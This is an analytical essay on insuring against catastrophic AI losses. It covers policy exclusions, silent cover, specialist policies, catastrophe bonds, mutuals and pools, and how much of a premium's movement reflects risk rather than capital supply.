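These policies would pay little in a catastrophe. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the total payout for claims arising from a single error. If one mistake leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit per claim is $5 million, the insurer owes at most $5 million in total.

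OpenAI has also bought cover for emerging AI risks. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that people familiar with the policy put its limit at up to $300 million, but another source said it was much lower. All agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face.

When Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026, it warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s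 IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

A prospectus is weak evidence about risk, because companies list everything that might go wrong so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. The filing also discloses rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when someone sues a company's leaders. A company about to list its shares would expect to pay more for this insurance however safe its AI is, so someone estimating AI risk from premiums could easily mistake the increase for evidence of that risk.

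The largest developers can afford to go without much insurance. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, more than six times the $20 billion that Trout gives as the most any company can insure commercially. Not all of that money is spare, since Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. But a company with that much cash doesn't need a $300 million policy to survive a loss of that size. It may buy insurance mainly because customers insist on it. Trout notes that business clients practically require general liability and cyber cover, which are not the policies that would be most informative about catastrophes.

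### Silent cover and new exclusions

Much of the AI risk that insurers already bear is not priced separately. A policy provides "silent" cover when its general wording includes a risk it never mentions. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. Many insurers don't know how large that exposure is because they have never asked their customers about it.

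Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that in September most policies still didn't mention AI and insurers had no common standard for covering it. Disputes over claims are more likely under such policies. Courts tend to favour the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous, so insurers could have to pay for AI losses they never meant to cover.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Since January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, has offered insurers an optional exclusion of generative AI from general liability policies. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November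 the exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies, and most brokers' clients had not checked whether they were still covered. A common worry, stated in the title of Allen (2026), is that *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

Exclusions can create a misleading price for AI risk. Suppose a company pays $100,000 for general liability insurance that covers AI without mentioning it. At renewal, the insurer excludes AI, keeps the premium at $100,000 and offers to cover AI separately for $20,000. The recorded price of AI risk has risen from nothing to $20,000, although the company's use of AI hasn't changed. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects many companies to buy back cover like this. AI premiums in the first few years may therefore mostly reflect insurers moving the risk from one policy to another.

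### Specialist policies and the capital behind them

A company that wants explicit AI cover can add it to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI, or buy a separate policy with a limit of up to $50 million. These policies cover losses such as false statements by a chatbot, leaked data and copyright infringement. Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive, scarce and often narrow. They believe insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates on data, standards and testing. Several contributors work for insurers, brokers or the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market, so the date may be optimistic.

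Some of the sellers are specialist firms called managing general agents, which select customers and set prices on behalf of insurers. The insurers supply the capital and may pass part of the risk to reinsurers. The capital behind an AI specialist's policy may therefore not be set aside for AI. If the insurers lose heavily on hurricanes, they can reduce the amount of coverage the agent is allowed to sell or demand a higher price.

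The price of a specialist policy may also contain little information about frontier models. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure of the underlying model, to avoid large numbers of claims at once. If insurers follow this advice, a law firm's AI premium will depend on how the firm uses AI, not on the chance that the model fails everywhere.

Claims data have the same gap. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only use AI barely appear. Underwriters could use these cases to estimate the cost of a copyright suit, but not how likely a model is to help someone disable a power grid.

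Insurers have enough capital to cover AI developers but will commit only a little of it to this risk. In mid-2026 reinsurers had record capital and were cutting their prices. US property and liability insurers hold about $1.1 trillion, so a $500 million AI claim would use less than 0.05% of it. Insurers are probably holding back for the reason Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon gives in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, which is that they can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes many losses at the same time. The price of AI cover could therefore change sharply if two or three insurers changed their minds, even in a year when prices in every other line of insurance were stable.

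### The prices on record

The available figures for catastrophic AI cover are estimates and proposals, not traded prices. The table compares them with Trout's figure for typical tech E&O policies.

| Cover | Yearly price as a share of the limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical tech E&O policy | 0.3% to 3% | Trout's account of an existing market |
| Catastrophic cover for a frontier developer, up to a few hundred million dollars | About 6% to 10% | Trout's conversations with insurers |
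| AI catastrophe bond | 10% to 14% | Reti and Weil's proposal |

In estimating 6% to 10%, Trout assumes that a law requires developers to buy the cover. A legal requirement guarantees insurers some customers, which should make them more willing to sell. Without one, Trout expects insurers to refuse, to charge more than 10% of the limit, or to add so many exclusions that the policy covers little. Even with a legal requirement, insurers would probably not offer limits much above $500 million. The largest policies in other industries, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions.

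Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% and propose a coupon (the yearly payment to investors) of 5 to 7 times that, which they call a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6. They cite Artemis data as showing historical risk multiples of roughly 2 to 5, but those figures already include the expected loss, and Reti and Weil add it again, which raises the coupon. At the top of the historical range, a bond with a 2% expected loss would pay 10%, the bottom of their proposed range. They may still be right that investors would want more for such an unfamiliar risk. But their coupon is less typical of past bonds than it looks, and it can't be used to estimate the expected loss because they assumed that loss when setting it.

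The estimate of the market's size is based on what developers might be willing to spend. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support $500 million of cover at a 10% coupon or about $357 million at 14%. So if scarcer capital raised the coupon, developers on a fixed budget would buy less cover, and the drop would not be visible in their total spending on insurance.

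### What an unsold bond would show

Reti and Weil argue that a failed sale would also be informative, because investors' refusal to buy AI bonds at plausible prices might mean that the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. The argument is reasonable, but scarce capital would also cause a sale to fail.

Suppose a developer will pay bond investors at most 12% a year. If investors expect to lose 2% a year and want five times their expected loss, they ask for 10% and the bond sells. If they come to expect a 3% loss, they ask for 15% and the bond doesn't sell. It also fails to sell if they still expect to lose 2% but ask for 14%, seven times their expected loss, because hurricanes have depleted their capital. A plausible price therefore depends on the state of the capital market.

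A failed bond sale is stronger evidence of hidden risk when few bonds fail to sell for other reasons. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a bond's risk is much higher than the models suggest. In a soft market, 80% of bonds with such hidden risk might fail to sell, compared with 10% of correctly modelled ones, so a failure would raise the observer's estimate to 67%. In a hard market, the failure rates might be 90% and 60%, and a failure would raise the estimate only to 27%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a failed sale in 2026, when money for catastrophe bonds was plentiful, would have been more informative than one in early 2023.

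Even in a soft market, investors could have other reasons to stay away. They know far less than a developer about its systems, which Trout and colleagues think severely limits the use of bonds for discovering the price of AI risk. Investors might also distrust the trigger, the rule that determines when they lose their money. Reti and Weil consider basing it on court awards, which are accurate but slow, and on technical events such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to resources, which are quicker but hard to define. A trigger based on losses across the industry avoids arguments about which company was at fault, but the bond's price would reveal little about any one developer. Finally, a fund might decide that a $100 million bond is too small to justify months of studying AI.

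An AI bond's failure to sell would be better evidence about AI risk if a cyber bond with a similar expected loss had sold easily in the same month. A general shortage of capital would then be an unlikely explanation, but the AI bond might still have failed because its payout trigger was badly designed or because investors feared an unfamiliar risk.

### How the market's structure affects the price

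The AI premium's exposure to capital supply depends partly on who puts up the money and how often they can change their terms.

| Arrangement | Source of capital | Effect of a shortage of insurance capital | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open market | Insurers and reinsurers | Strong at every renewal | Competing underwriters |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Strong when the bond is sold, weak until it matures | Investors bidding for the bond |
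| Industry mutual | AI developers, with some reinsurance | Mostly limited to the reinsured part | An insurer that the developers own |
| Compulsory pool | Insurers, by law | Weaker than in the open market | The pool, probably under a regulator |
| Self-insurance | The developer | Slight | Nobody outside the company |

In the open market, capital supply can raise or lower the price. Trout considers a law that would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover each but let insurers exclude catastrophes. Several insurers would probably compete to sell this cover, and some would probably underprice it, particularly if the law let financially weak insurers take part. There would be plenty of quotes, but most would be based on small, frequent losses.

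A bond usually lasts about three years, so its price responds to capital supply less often than that of a yearly policy. A developer that sold a bond at 10% would go on paying 10% if capital became scarce six months later. Reti and Weil would add to the coupon a surcharge that changes with an independent score of each developer's safety practices. A capital shortage would not affect the score, but the score would come from auditors and testing organisations, so the surcharge would not reflect investors' judgement of the risk.

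A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. In an AI mutual, the developers would cover one another against catastrophes and take back any surplus, so the premium would not have to include a profit for outside investors. Suppose a mutual keeps half of a $100 million policy with a $2 million expected loss, charges only the expected loss for that half, and reinsures the rest. If reinsurers charge twice their expected loss, the premium is $3 million. If they raise their price to five times their expected loss, the premium is $6 million. In the open market, the same change would raise the premium for the whole policy from $4 million to $10 million. The mutual's premium still doubles although the expected loss has not changed, so a mutual would reduce the noise but not remove it.

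A mutual with so few members would also have trouble raising enough capital. Trout suggests limits of about $2 billion or more per developer. If five members each paid 2% of that a year, the mutual would collect $200 million annually and need ten years of premiums to cover one full loss. It would have to start with a large fund or collect the money after a disaster, in which case one developer's accident would raise the others' payments even if it revealed nothing about their own systems. But the members understand the technology better than any outside insurer, and each would have good reason to object if a reckless rival paid too little.

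The pool is Trout's second choice. If the developers failed to form a mutual, the government would make insurers cover them together through a joint underwriting association. Those insurers would still want a return on their capital, but they could not withdraw whenever capital became scarce. Trout expects a more concentrated market to vary less over the cycle, and cites insurance for US nuclear power as evidence. One industry is limited evidence, and a single seller's price might be steady because the seller is slow to notice changes in risk. There would also be no rival quotes to compare that price with.

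Some real arrangements combine several of these. Under US law, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the plants' operators jointly cover about the next $13 billion, and the government takes on the rest. A similar scheme for AI would produce a market price only for the first layer, which the insurer would pay in full whether the accident was moderate or enormous.

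The biggest developers may avoid all of this by insuring themselves through captives. Trout expects them to do so if the law allows it. A captive's premium is a payment from one part of a company to another, and outsiders may never see it. Capital supply affects that premium only if the captive buys reinsurance.

Capital supply can also affect which developers have a visible premium. If scarce capital makes outside cover expensive, the richest companies can switch to captives (insurers they own), and the average visible premium may change simply because it no longer includes them.

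### When an AI disaster also costs insurers their capital

A hurricane can reduce insurers' capital without changing the risk from AI, and outsiders can at least look up when hurricanes happened. An AI disaster would change both the risk from AI and the supply of capital at the same time, in three connected ways.

First, insurers would have to pay claims, including those under policies that silently cover AI. Second, their investments would probably lose value. Trout and colleagues report that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, since the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. They add that even an insurer with no AI customers would suffer if those shares crashed. Third, AI developers would be worth less. This would hurt a mutual most, because it would have to ask its members for money just when they found it hardest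 to raise.

Investment losses could easily be the largest part of an insurer's losses from an AI disaster. For example, an insurer with $10 billion of capital might have $6 billion invested in shares. If the disaster brings $500 million of claims and share prices fall by 30%, the insurer loses $1.8 billion on its investments and $2.3 billion in total, of which claims are less than a quarter.

Suppose the disaster also leads underwriters to raise their estimate of the expected loss on the $100 million policy from $2 million to $3 million a year. If the multiple rises from 2 to 4 because capital is scarce, the premium goes from $4 million to $12 million. An outsider who assumed the old multiple would conclude that the risk had tripled, when underwriters think it has risen by half.

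The outsider could look at hurricane premiums to see how much more insurers were charging for capital. Cyber and general liability premiums would be a worse guide because those policies may cover AI losses without explicitly mentioning them. Their prices could therefore rise partly because of AI risk, and subtracting the whole increase would remove some of the information the outsider wanted.

AI shares could also crash without any disaster, for example if AI companies earned less than investors had hoped. Insurers would lose capital and might raise their prices, and developers short of money would build new models more slowly. The AI premium could then rise while the danger was falling.

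Investors would want to be paid in advance for this connection, because an AI bond, unlike a hurricane bond, would probably lose money just when a pension fund's shares were also falling. If investors count each dollar lost at such a time as $1.50, they will want 3% a year for a bond with a 2% expected loss, even if capital is abundant and they trust the risk model completely. A hurricane bond's multiple is therefore a poor benchmark for an AI bond.

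Reti and Weil acknowledge this problem and suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. Investors would want the coupon to cover the cost of the hedge, so the price of AI cover would depend on the price of these bets as well as the supply of insurance capital. The hedge could also fail, since an AI system might cause great harm without lowering the particular shares the investor had bet against.

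### The case for a crude price

The case for AI insurance doesn't depend on premiums measuring risk accurately. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to judge how well each developer manages its technology, but expects them to base premiums on things they can check, such as the size of a company's operations and the sectors that use its products. A developer that doubled its operations might then pay about twice as much, whatever multiple of expected losses insurers were charging. The premium would discourage careless expansion even if it did not reward good safety research.

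The strongest argument for a crude price is that the alternative is often no price at all. Suppose a developer pays $10 million for the $100 million policy, which is five times its expected loss and $8 million above it. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a disaster that does $50 billion of damage. Society's expected loss from that disaster is $50 million a year, but the premium reflects almost none of it because the insurer would pay at most $100 million. The premium could therefore be far above the insurer's expected payout and still be too low as a charge for the danger.

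Insurers can also do useful things that don't depend on the exact price. Cyber insurers often refuse to cover a company that lets employees log in with only a password, and an AI insurer could demand protection against malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use safety test results in place of the claims history they lack, and retest as the systems change. Trout adds that insurers have coped much better with risks they recognised but couldn't measure well than with risks they never thought about, such as a terrorist attack on the scale of September 11. Having to quote any price for an AI catastrophe would at least make someone think through how it might happen.

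These are good reasons to want insurance, but they support using the premium as an incentive more than as an estimate of risk. The two uses also conflict once cover is compulsory. A developer could not drop its policy when capital became scarce, so a bad hurricane season might raise its costs as much as a serious failure in its own safety tests.

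## How much noise an AI premium would carry

How much capital supply distorts an AI premium depends on how far the multiple tends to move in a year compared with the risk. There is no history of AI premiums from which to measure either, so the calculation below uses the multiple's movement in catastrophe bonds and tries several assumptions about the risk.

### One price, many possible risks

The middle of Reti and Weil's proposed range is a yearly price of 12% of the limit. At a multiple of 6, that price implies an expected loss of 2%, the figure they assumed. If capital becomes plentiful and the multiple falls to 3, the price halves to 6% although the risk is the same. An outsider who still divides by 6 concludes that the risk has fallen to 1%. If the risk also doubles to 4% in that year, the price stays at 12% and the outsider still estimates the risk at 2%.

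Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition:

change in log premium = change in log risk + change in log multiple.

Doubling adds 0.69 to a logarithm and halving subtracts 0.69, so in the example they cancel. Let s be the standard deviation of the yearly change in log risk, which is roughly the size of a typical change, and let n be the same for the multiple. If the two changes are independent, their variances add up, and

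share of variance due to risk = s² / (s² + n²).

The table uses an assumed n of 0.25, so the multiple rises by 28% or falls by 22% in a typical year. The last two columns also depend on the assumption that changes follow a bell curve centred on zero.

| Typical yearly change in risk (s) | Share of variance due to risk | Chance that premium and risk move in the same direction | Best estimate of the rise in risk when the premium rises 50% |
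|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (about 10%) | 14% | 62% | 6% |
| 0.25 (about 28%) | 50% | 75% | 22% |
| 0.7 (doubling or halving) | 89% | 89% | 43% |

For the last column, the outsider multiplies the change in log premium, 0.41, by the share due to risk and converts the result to a percentage. Even the best estimate is rough. In the middle row, the true rise has about a two-thirds chance of being between 3% and 46%.

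"Risk" here means the expected loss as underwriters see it, so the right row depends on how often they revise their view. Cyber insurers hardly changed their prices when Anthropic announced Mythos, and several seemed to be waiting for claims. If AI underwriters behave the same way, s might be 0.1 in nine years out of ten and 0.7 in the tenth. Risk would then account for 48% of the variance in the long run, but most of that would come from the rare years of large revisions. If the premium doubled, the chance that this was one of those years would rise from 10% to about 42%. If the premium rose by 10%, the chance would fall to about 4%. Small changes between renewals would therefore deserve very little attention.

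That calculation assumes that multiples don't make sudden jumps of their own, which is not true of catastrophe bonds.

### How far bond multiples move

Artemis reports average multiples for new catastrophe bonds by quarter, for 2023 in *Cat bond investors secured higher risk-adjusted returns in 2023 as multiple rises* and for 2025 in its *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

| Quarter | 2023 | 2025 | Average yearly change in the log |
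|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.52 | 3.54 | −0.22 |
| Second | 4.82 | 3.14 | −0.21 |
| Third | 6.87 | 2.84 | −0.44 |
| Fourth | 3.68 | 2.44 | −0.21 |

Three of the four changes are slightly smaller than the assumed 0.25. The third quarter is an outlier, and Artemis cautions that quarterly averages can be volatile because the types of disaster covered vary. The averages are also unweighted, so a $20 million bond counts as much as a $700 million one.

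Multiples rose faster than they later fell. The second-quarter average rose from 2.23 in 2021 to 4.82 in 2023, or 0.39 a year in logs, and the third-quarter average rose from 2.05 to 6.87, or 0.60 a year. If s is 0.25, risk accounts for 50% of the variance when n is 0.25, 29% when n is 0.39, and 15% when n is 0.60. An n of 0.25 therefore seems about right for a softening market but too low for a hardening one.

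These averages probably overstate the swings in one respect, because part of each change comes from sponsors selling riskier or safer bonds than before. But averaging over dozens of bonds cancels out the peculiarities of each, whereas an outsider studying AI might have only two or three privately negotiated policies.

Some of the noise comes from outside insurance. Gürtler, Hibbeln and Winkelvos (2016), in *The Impact of the Financial Crisis and Natural Catastrophes on CAT Bonds*, find that the financial crisis and Hurricane Katrina both had a significant effect on bond premiums. They attribute the rise after natural catastrophes mainly to investors charging more per unit of modelled expected loss. Herrmann and Hibbeln (2021), in *Seasonality in catastrophe bonds and market-implied catastrophe arrival frequencies*, find that when the extra yield on ordinary corporate bonds rises by 1 percentage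 point, catastrophe bond spreads rise by about 0.41 points, other things equal. A credit crisis that added 5 points to that extra yield would add about 2 points to catastrophe bond spreads, and if an AI bond reacted in the same way, its price would rise from 12% to about 14%.

An AI bond might also become cheaper as investors got used to it. According to Artemis, the average multiple on Beazley's cyber bonds fell from 10.71 in 2024 to 6.84 in late 2025, a log change of −0.45. Cyber bonds sold in that last quarter averaged 6.49, close to the 6 assumed here for AI, so a similar decline seems plausible.

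Changes that outsiders can foresee add less noise to the risk estimate. *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (Evans, 2026) describes spreads still declining in October, and *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November* (Evans, 2026) reports that the decline continued that month, apart from a slight rise in the last week. The fund manager Plenum thinks spreads could drop another 10% in 2027, according to *Cat bond risk spreads may decrease 10% in 2027* (Willard, 2026). An outsider who trusted that forecast and saw an AI price fall from 12% to 10.8% would leave the estimated risk at 2%.

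Over a longer period, multiples this low are more likely to rise than fall. If they went from their average in the second quarter of 2026 back to their average in the second quarter of 2023, a premium would be 2.1 times as high. Nobody has shown that they can predict when such a turn will come, so an outsider can adjust for the likely direction of the change but not its timing.

### When risk and the multiple move together

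The formula for the share also assumes that a change in risk has no effect on the multiple. Bodoff and Gan (2021) point out that in practice multiples fall as the expected loss rises. In the second quarter of 2026, the riskiest bond had 100 times the expected loss of the safest but at most 13 times its spread. If a power law connects those two bonds, the spread rises with roughly the 0.56 power of the expected loss, so doubling the expected loss raises the spread by only about 47%.

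If AI prices followed the same rule, the share of variance due to risk would be 24% instead of 50% when s and n are both 0.25. An outsider who knew the rule could divide each change in log premium by 0.56 to correct the size of the risk component, but this would also multiply the noise by 1.8. Two bonds are little evidence for the exact power, but any power below 1 would reduce the share of variance due to risk.

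An AI disaster would raise both risk and the multiple, because it would alarm underwriters and cost insurers capital. An outsider who assumed a constant multiple would then overestimate the rise in risk.

With a correlation of r between the two changes, the variance of the change in log premium becomes

s² + n² + 2rsn.

If s and n are both 0.25 and r is 0.5, the three terms are equal. A third of the variance comes from risk, a third from capital, and a third from both jointly, which no formula can divide fairly between them. The premium now moves in the same direction as risk 83% of the time instead of 75%. But the outsider should still attribute only half of any change in the log premium to risk, and the changes are now larger.

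A boom could do the opposite, because rapid progress in AI might make the systems more dangerous and also raise the value of the AI shares that insurers own. With more capital, insurers would accept a lower multiple just as the risk was growing. If r is −0.5, the premium moves in the same direction as risk only 67% of the time, and it moves less. This may be the more troubling case, because booms can last for years and give no obvious sign that anything needs correcting. The size of the effect would depend on how much of their money insurers keep in shares.

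### Levels and changes

The same noise matters much less when estimating the rough size of the risk. Suppose one expert thinks the expected loss on the AI policy is 0.1% of the limit a year and another thinks it is 10%. A price of 12% would be 120 times the first estimate and 1.2 times the second. Neither multiple is plausible, so the price is good evidence that underwriters disagree with both experts. If the true multiple is between 2 and 6, the underwriters expect to lose between 2% and 6% of the limit a year.

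The formula gives the same answer. If the hundredfold range of expert opinion and the threefold range of multiples each cover about 95% of the possibilities, the standard deviations of their natural logs are 1.15 and 0.27. Differences in risk then account for 95% of the variance in the log price.

A regulator who wants to know whether AI has become more dangerous since last year is in a worse position. The expected loss might rise from 2% to 2.8% while the multiple of expected loss that insurers charge falls from 6 to 4.3. The price would still be about 12%, so it would not reveal the 40% increase in risk. The multiple on catastrophe bonds has fallen by more than this in some years.

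Comparisons over longer periods are better, because multiples tend to return to their average while changes in risk can accumulate. Suppose 70% of any gap between the log multiple and its long-run average remains a year later, and that risk changes by an independent 0.25 each year. Changes in risk then account for 50% of the variance in the premium's change over one year, 64% over five years and 76% over ten. A premium might therefore be fairly good evidence that AI was riskier in 2036 than in 2026, but that evidence would arrive long after it would have been most useful.

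The underwriters may still be wrong about the risk. If they have no real idea how large it is and settle on 12% because another insurer did, an outsider who knows the exact multiple will recover only their guess.

### Dividing by the price of other risks

The most obvious remedy is to divide the AI premium by a price index for risks unrelated to AI. Froot and O'Connell found that price shocks were highly correlated across all kinds of catastrophe cover, as this method requires. If an AI price rises from 12% to 15% while the index rises by 20%, the adjusted price is 12.5%, and the estimated increase in risk falls from 25% to 4%.

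Dividing by an index also brings in the index's own movements. If the AI multiple and the index are equally volatile with correlation r, the remaining noise has variance 2n²(1 − r). The table keeps s and n at 0.25.

| Correlation between AI multiple and index | Remaining noise | Share of variance due to risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 38% |

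At a correlation of 0.5, the adjustment does not improve the estimate, and below that it makes the estimate worse. An outsider could avoid this by removing only part of the index's movement, but knowing how much to remove requires knowing the correlation. That would take years of data on AI multiples, which an outsider has to estimate because no one publishes them.

Beazley's cyber bonds allow a rough test of the method on a new risk. Their average spread fell by 28% between 2024 and late 2025, while the average multiple across the whole bond market fell by 12% between the last quarters of those years. Someone who saw only the spreads and divided by the market multiple would conclude that cyber risk had fallen by 18%, when the modelled expected loss had risen by 21%. Dividing by the market multiple removed only about a quarter of the error, measured in logs. The dates don't match perfectly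 and there are only a handful of bonds, but it is clear enough that the adjustment failed because investors had become more comfortable with cyber risk in particular, which an index of hurricane prices could not reflect.

The estimate also depends on which price index is used to adjust the premium. At the 2026 renewals, the risk-adjusted price of property catastrophe reinsurance fell by 16%, while casualty reinsurance mostly became more expensive. Dividing an unchanged AI liability premium by the property index would make AI look 19% riskier. A casualty index would more closely track the capital that backs AI cover, but it would also include the rising cost of ordinary lawsuits and perhaps some AI claims.

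Even a catastrophe bond index can mislead if the mix of bonds in it changes. The average multiple fell from 6.87 to 3.68 between the third and fourth quarters of 2023. Dividing an unchanged AI premium by that multiple would make the risk look 87% higher in the fourth quarter. An index that tracks the same types of contract over time and holds their expected loss constant would avoid most of this distortion.

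### Comparing developers on one date

Two developers that buy the same cover on the same day face the same capital market. Suppose one pays 12% and the other 18%. Their expected losses are 2% and 3% if the multiple is 6 for both, or 4% and 6% if it is 3. Either way, the second developer's expected loss is 1.5 times the first's, so the outsider can compare their risk without knowing the multiple.

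The remaining noise is specific to each policy. For example, one buyer may negotiate better, or one insurer may have just had a bad year. If this adds 0.1 to the standard deviation of each log premium, the gap between the two has a standard deviation of 0.14. The observed gap of 0.41 is almost three times that, so this noise is unlikely to have reversed the ranking.

The ratio between two developers' premiums is a less safe guide to their relative risk. If riskier cover is priced at a lower multiple of expected loss, as Bodoff and Gan describe, a premium 1.5 times as high implies a risk more than 1.5 times as high. Under the 0.56 power from the bond example, the second developer would be about twice as risky. The comparison also needs matching limits, deductibles and exclusions, and some allowance for size, since a developer with more customers has more chances to cause a loss. It works best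 if one underwriter quotes for both.

But this remedy removes everything the developers have in common. If every company's models become twice as dangerous in the same year, both premiums double and the ratio stays at 1.5. A regulator could use such comparisons to find the most careless developer, but not to tell whether frontier AI as a whole was becoming more dangerous.

### Averaging over several years

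Averaging premiums over time works well against errors that change quickly, but less well against the effect of capital conditions, which change slowly. By Lane and Beckwith's dating, each hard or soft market in catastrophe bonds lasts from two to about four years, so a three-year average can easily fall within a single phase.

If 70% of any gap from the long-run average persists each year, as assumed above, a three-year average removes only 13% of the noise in the level of the premium, and a ten-year average removes 36%. If multiples were independent from year to year, a three-year average would remove 42%.

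A multi-year average lags behind a rising risk. If the expected loss is 1% in the first year, 2% in the second and 4% in the third, the three-year average is 2.3%, little more than half the current figure. This lag might be acceptable for earthquake cover, where the hazard hardly changes in a decade, but frontier developers replace their models so often that a ten-year average would not describe any model they still sell.

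### Extracting frequencies from bond prices

Herrmann and Hibbeln managed to recover information about risk from catastrophe bond prices by using something that has no effect on the supply of capital, namely the calendar. Hurricanes arrive mostly between July and October, so the danger to a bond depends on how much of the season remains before it matures. They calculate

season-adjusted expected loss = yearly expected loss × hurricane seasons remaining ÷ years remaining.

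The spread on a hurricane bond that matures at the end of December should fall steeply between the end of June and the end of September, even if nobody has learned anything. The modelling firm AIR estimates that 96.2% of a year's hurricanes occur in the second half. If the bond has an expected loss of 2% a year, its expected loss at the end of June is 1.92% over the remaining six months, a yearly rate of 3.85%. By the end of September, 20.4% of the year's hurricanes are still to come, and the yearly rate is down to 1.63%.

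In quarterly data on 386 catastrophe bonds from 2002 to 2017, the season explains up to 47% of the movement in the spreads of bonds that cover a single type of disaster. Herrmann and Hibbeln also estimated the share of hurricanes that arrive in each month by finding the shares that best fitted the spreads on 84 US hurricane bonds. They estimated that 77% of hurricanes arrive from July to September, compared with 76% in AIR's model.

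The prices of European storm bonds implied that 37% of the risk came from July to September, when AIR expects no winter storms. Herrmann and Hibbeln say this is probably because many of these bonds also cover summer hail and thunderstorms, which AIR's winter storm figures leave out. Prices can therefore contain real information about risk that is missing from a model's standard output.

But the method estimates only how the danger is spread over the year, not the total. Because the shares must add up to 100%, they would not change if hurricanes became twice as likely in every month, and the higher spreads would look the same as if the multiple had risen. The calculation also takes the modeller's yearly expected loss as given and assumes the same seasonal pattern every year. It relies on outside data, including a reinsurance price index, to account for the price of capital.

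AI failures have no known season, but the release of a new model might serve as a substitute. Suppose a developer plans a major release in a year and has sold two bonds, one maturing just before the release and the other a year later. If the first pays 12% a year and the second 15%, investors are charging about 18% for the second year. If the multiple is the same in both years, they consider the second year 1.5 times as dangerous as the first.

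This would cancel the common multiple, as comparing two developers does, and could show whether investors feared the new model. But investors also want to be paid for holding a bond that is hard to sell. *Trading and liquidity in the catastrophe bond market* (Herrmann and Hibbeln, 2023) finds that catastrophe bonds are easier to trade close to maturity. The longer AI bond would probably be harder to sell, so part of its extra 3 points could be compensation for that rather than for the risk of the new model.

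Seasonality is more immediately useful for correcting a price index. Evans links the decline in bond spreads in October 2026 partly to the time of year. An outsider who divided an AI premium by those spreads without adjusting for the season would mistake the end of hurricane season for cheaper capital.

### Publishing the expected loss

Insurers could remove the problem by reporting the expected loss separately from the premium. A developer's policy might show a price of 12% and an expected loss of 2%. If the price fell to 6% the next year and the expected loss stayed at 2%, readers could attribute the drop to cheaper capital rather than safer AI. With s at 0.25, the share of variance due to risk would rise from 50% to 100%, though only for risk as the insurer states it.

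Catastrophe bonds already work this way, and their published expected losses have been reasonably accurate. Artemis' *Modelled expected loss figures for catastrophe bonds close to reality* describes a Lane Financial paper that found actual losses were very close to modelled ones. But Artemis more recently reported actual losses averaging 0.84% a year, below the modelled expectation. A long run without a great disaster could explain this gap, since a few rare years account for much of the expected loss.

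Checking an AI estimate would be much harder. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of a loss that uses up the whole limit, and the losses are independent. The chance of no such loss in ten years is 36%. If the true annual figure is 4%, the chance is still 13%. Ten years without such a loss would therefore favour the lower estimate, but not by enough to establish which is right.

A reported estimate also lacks the main attraction of a premium, which is that the insurer has money at stake. An insurer may even gain from reporting the wrong expected loss, since a low figure could let it set aside less for claims and a high one could help it justify its price to a regulator. Several insurers' estimates would be better than one, though they might all rely on the same consultant.

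The price adds little information once the expected loss is public. Beer and Braun (2022), in *Market-Consistent Valuation of Natural Catastrophe Risk*, extract the disaster frequencies implied by catastrophe bond prices and show that the time to maturity and the modelled probability of a loss can explain them. Investors seem to start from the modelled probability and add a charge that depends on the market.

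The price would still help a regulator check whether insurers report expected losses honestly, though it would reveal only the crudest misstatements. An insurer that charged 12% and reported an expected loss of 0.1% would be claiming a multiple of 120, and the regulator could reasonably ask for an explanation. But multiples on bonds sold in the same quarter can range from 2 to 15, so a price of 12% is compatible with any reported expected loss from 0.8% to 6%.
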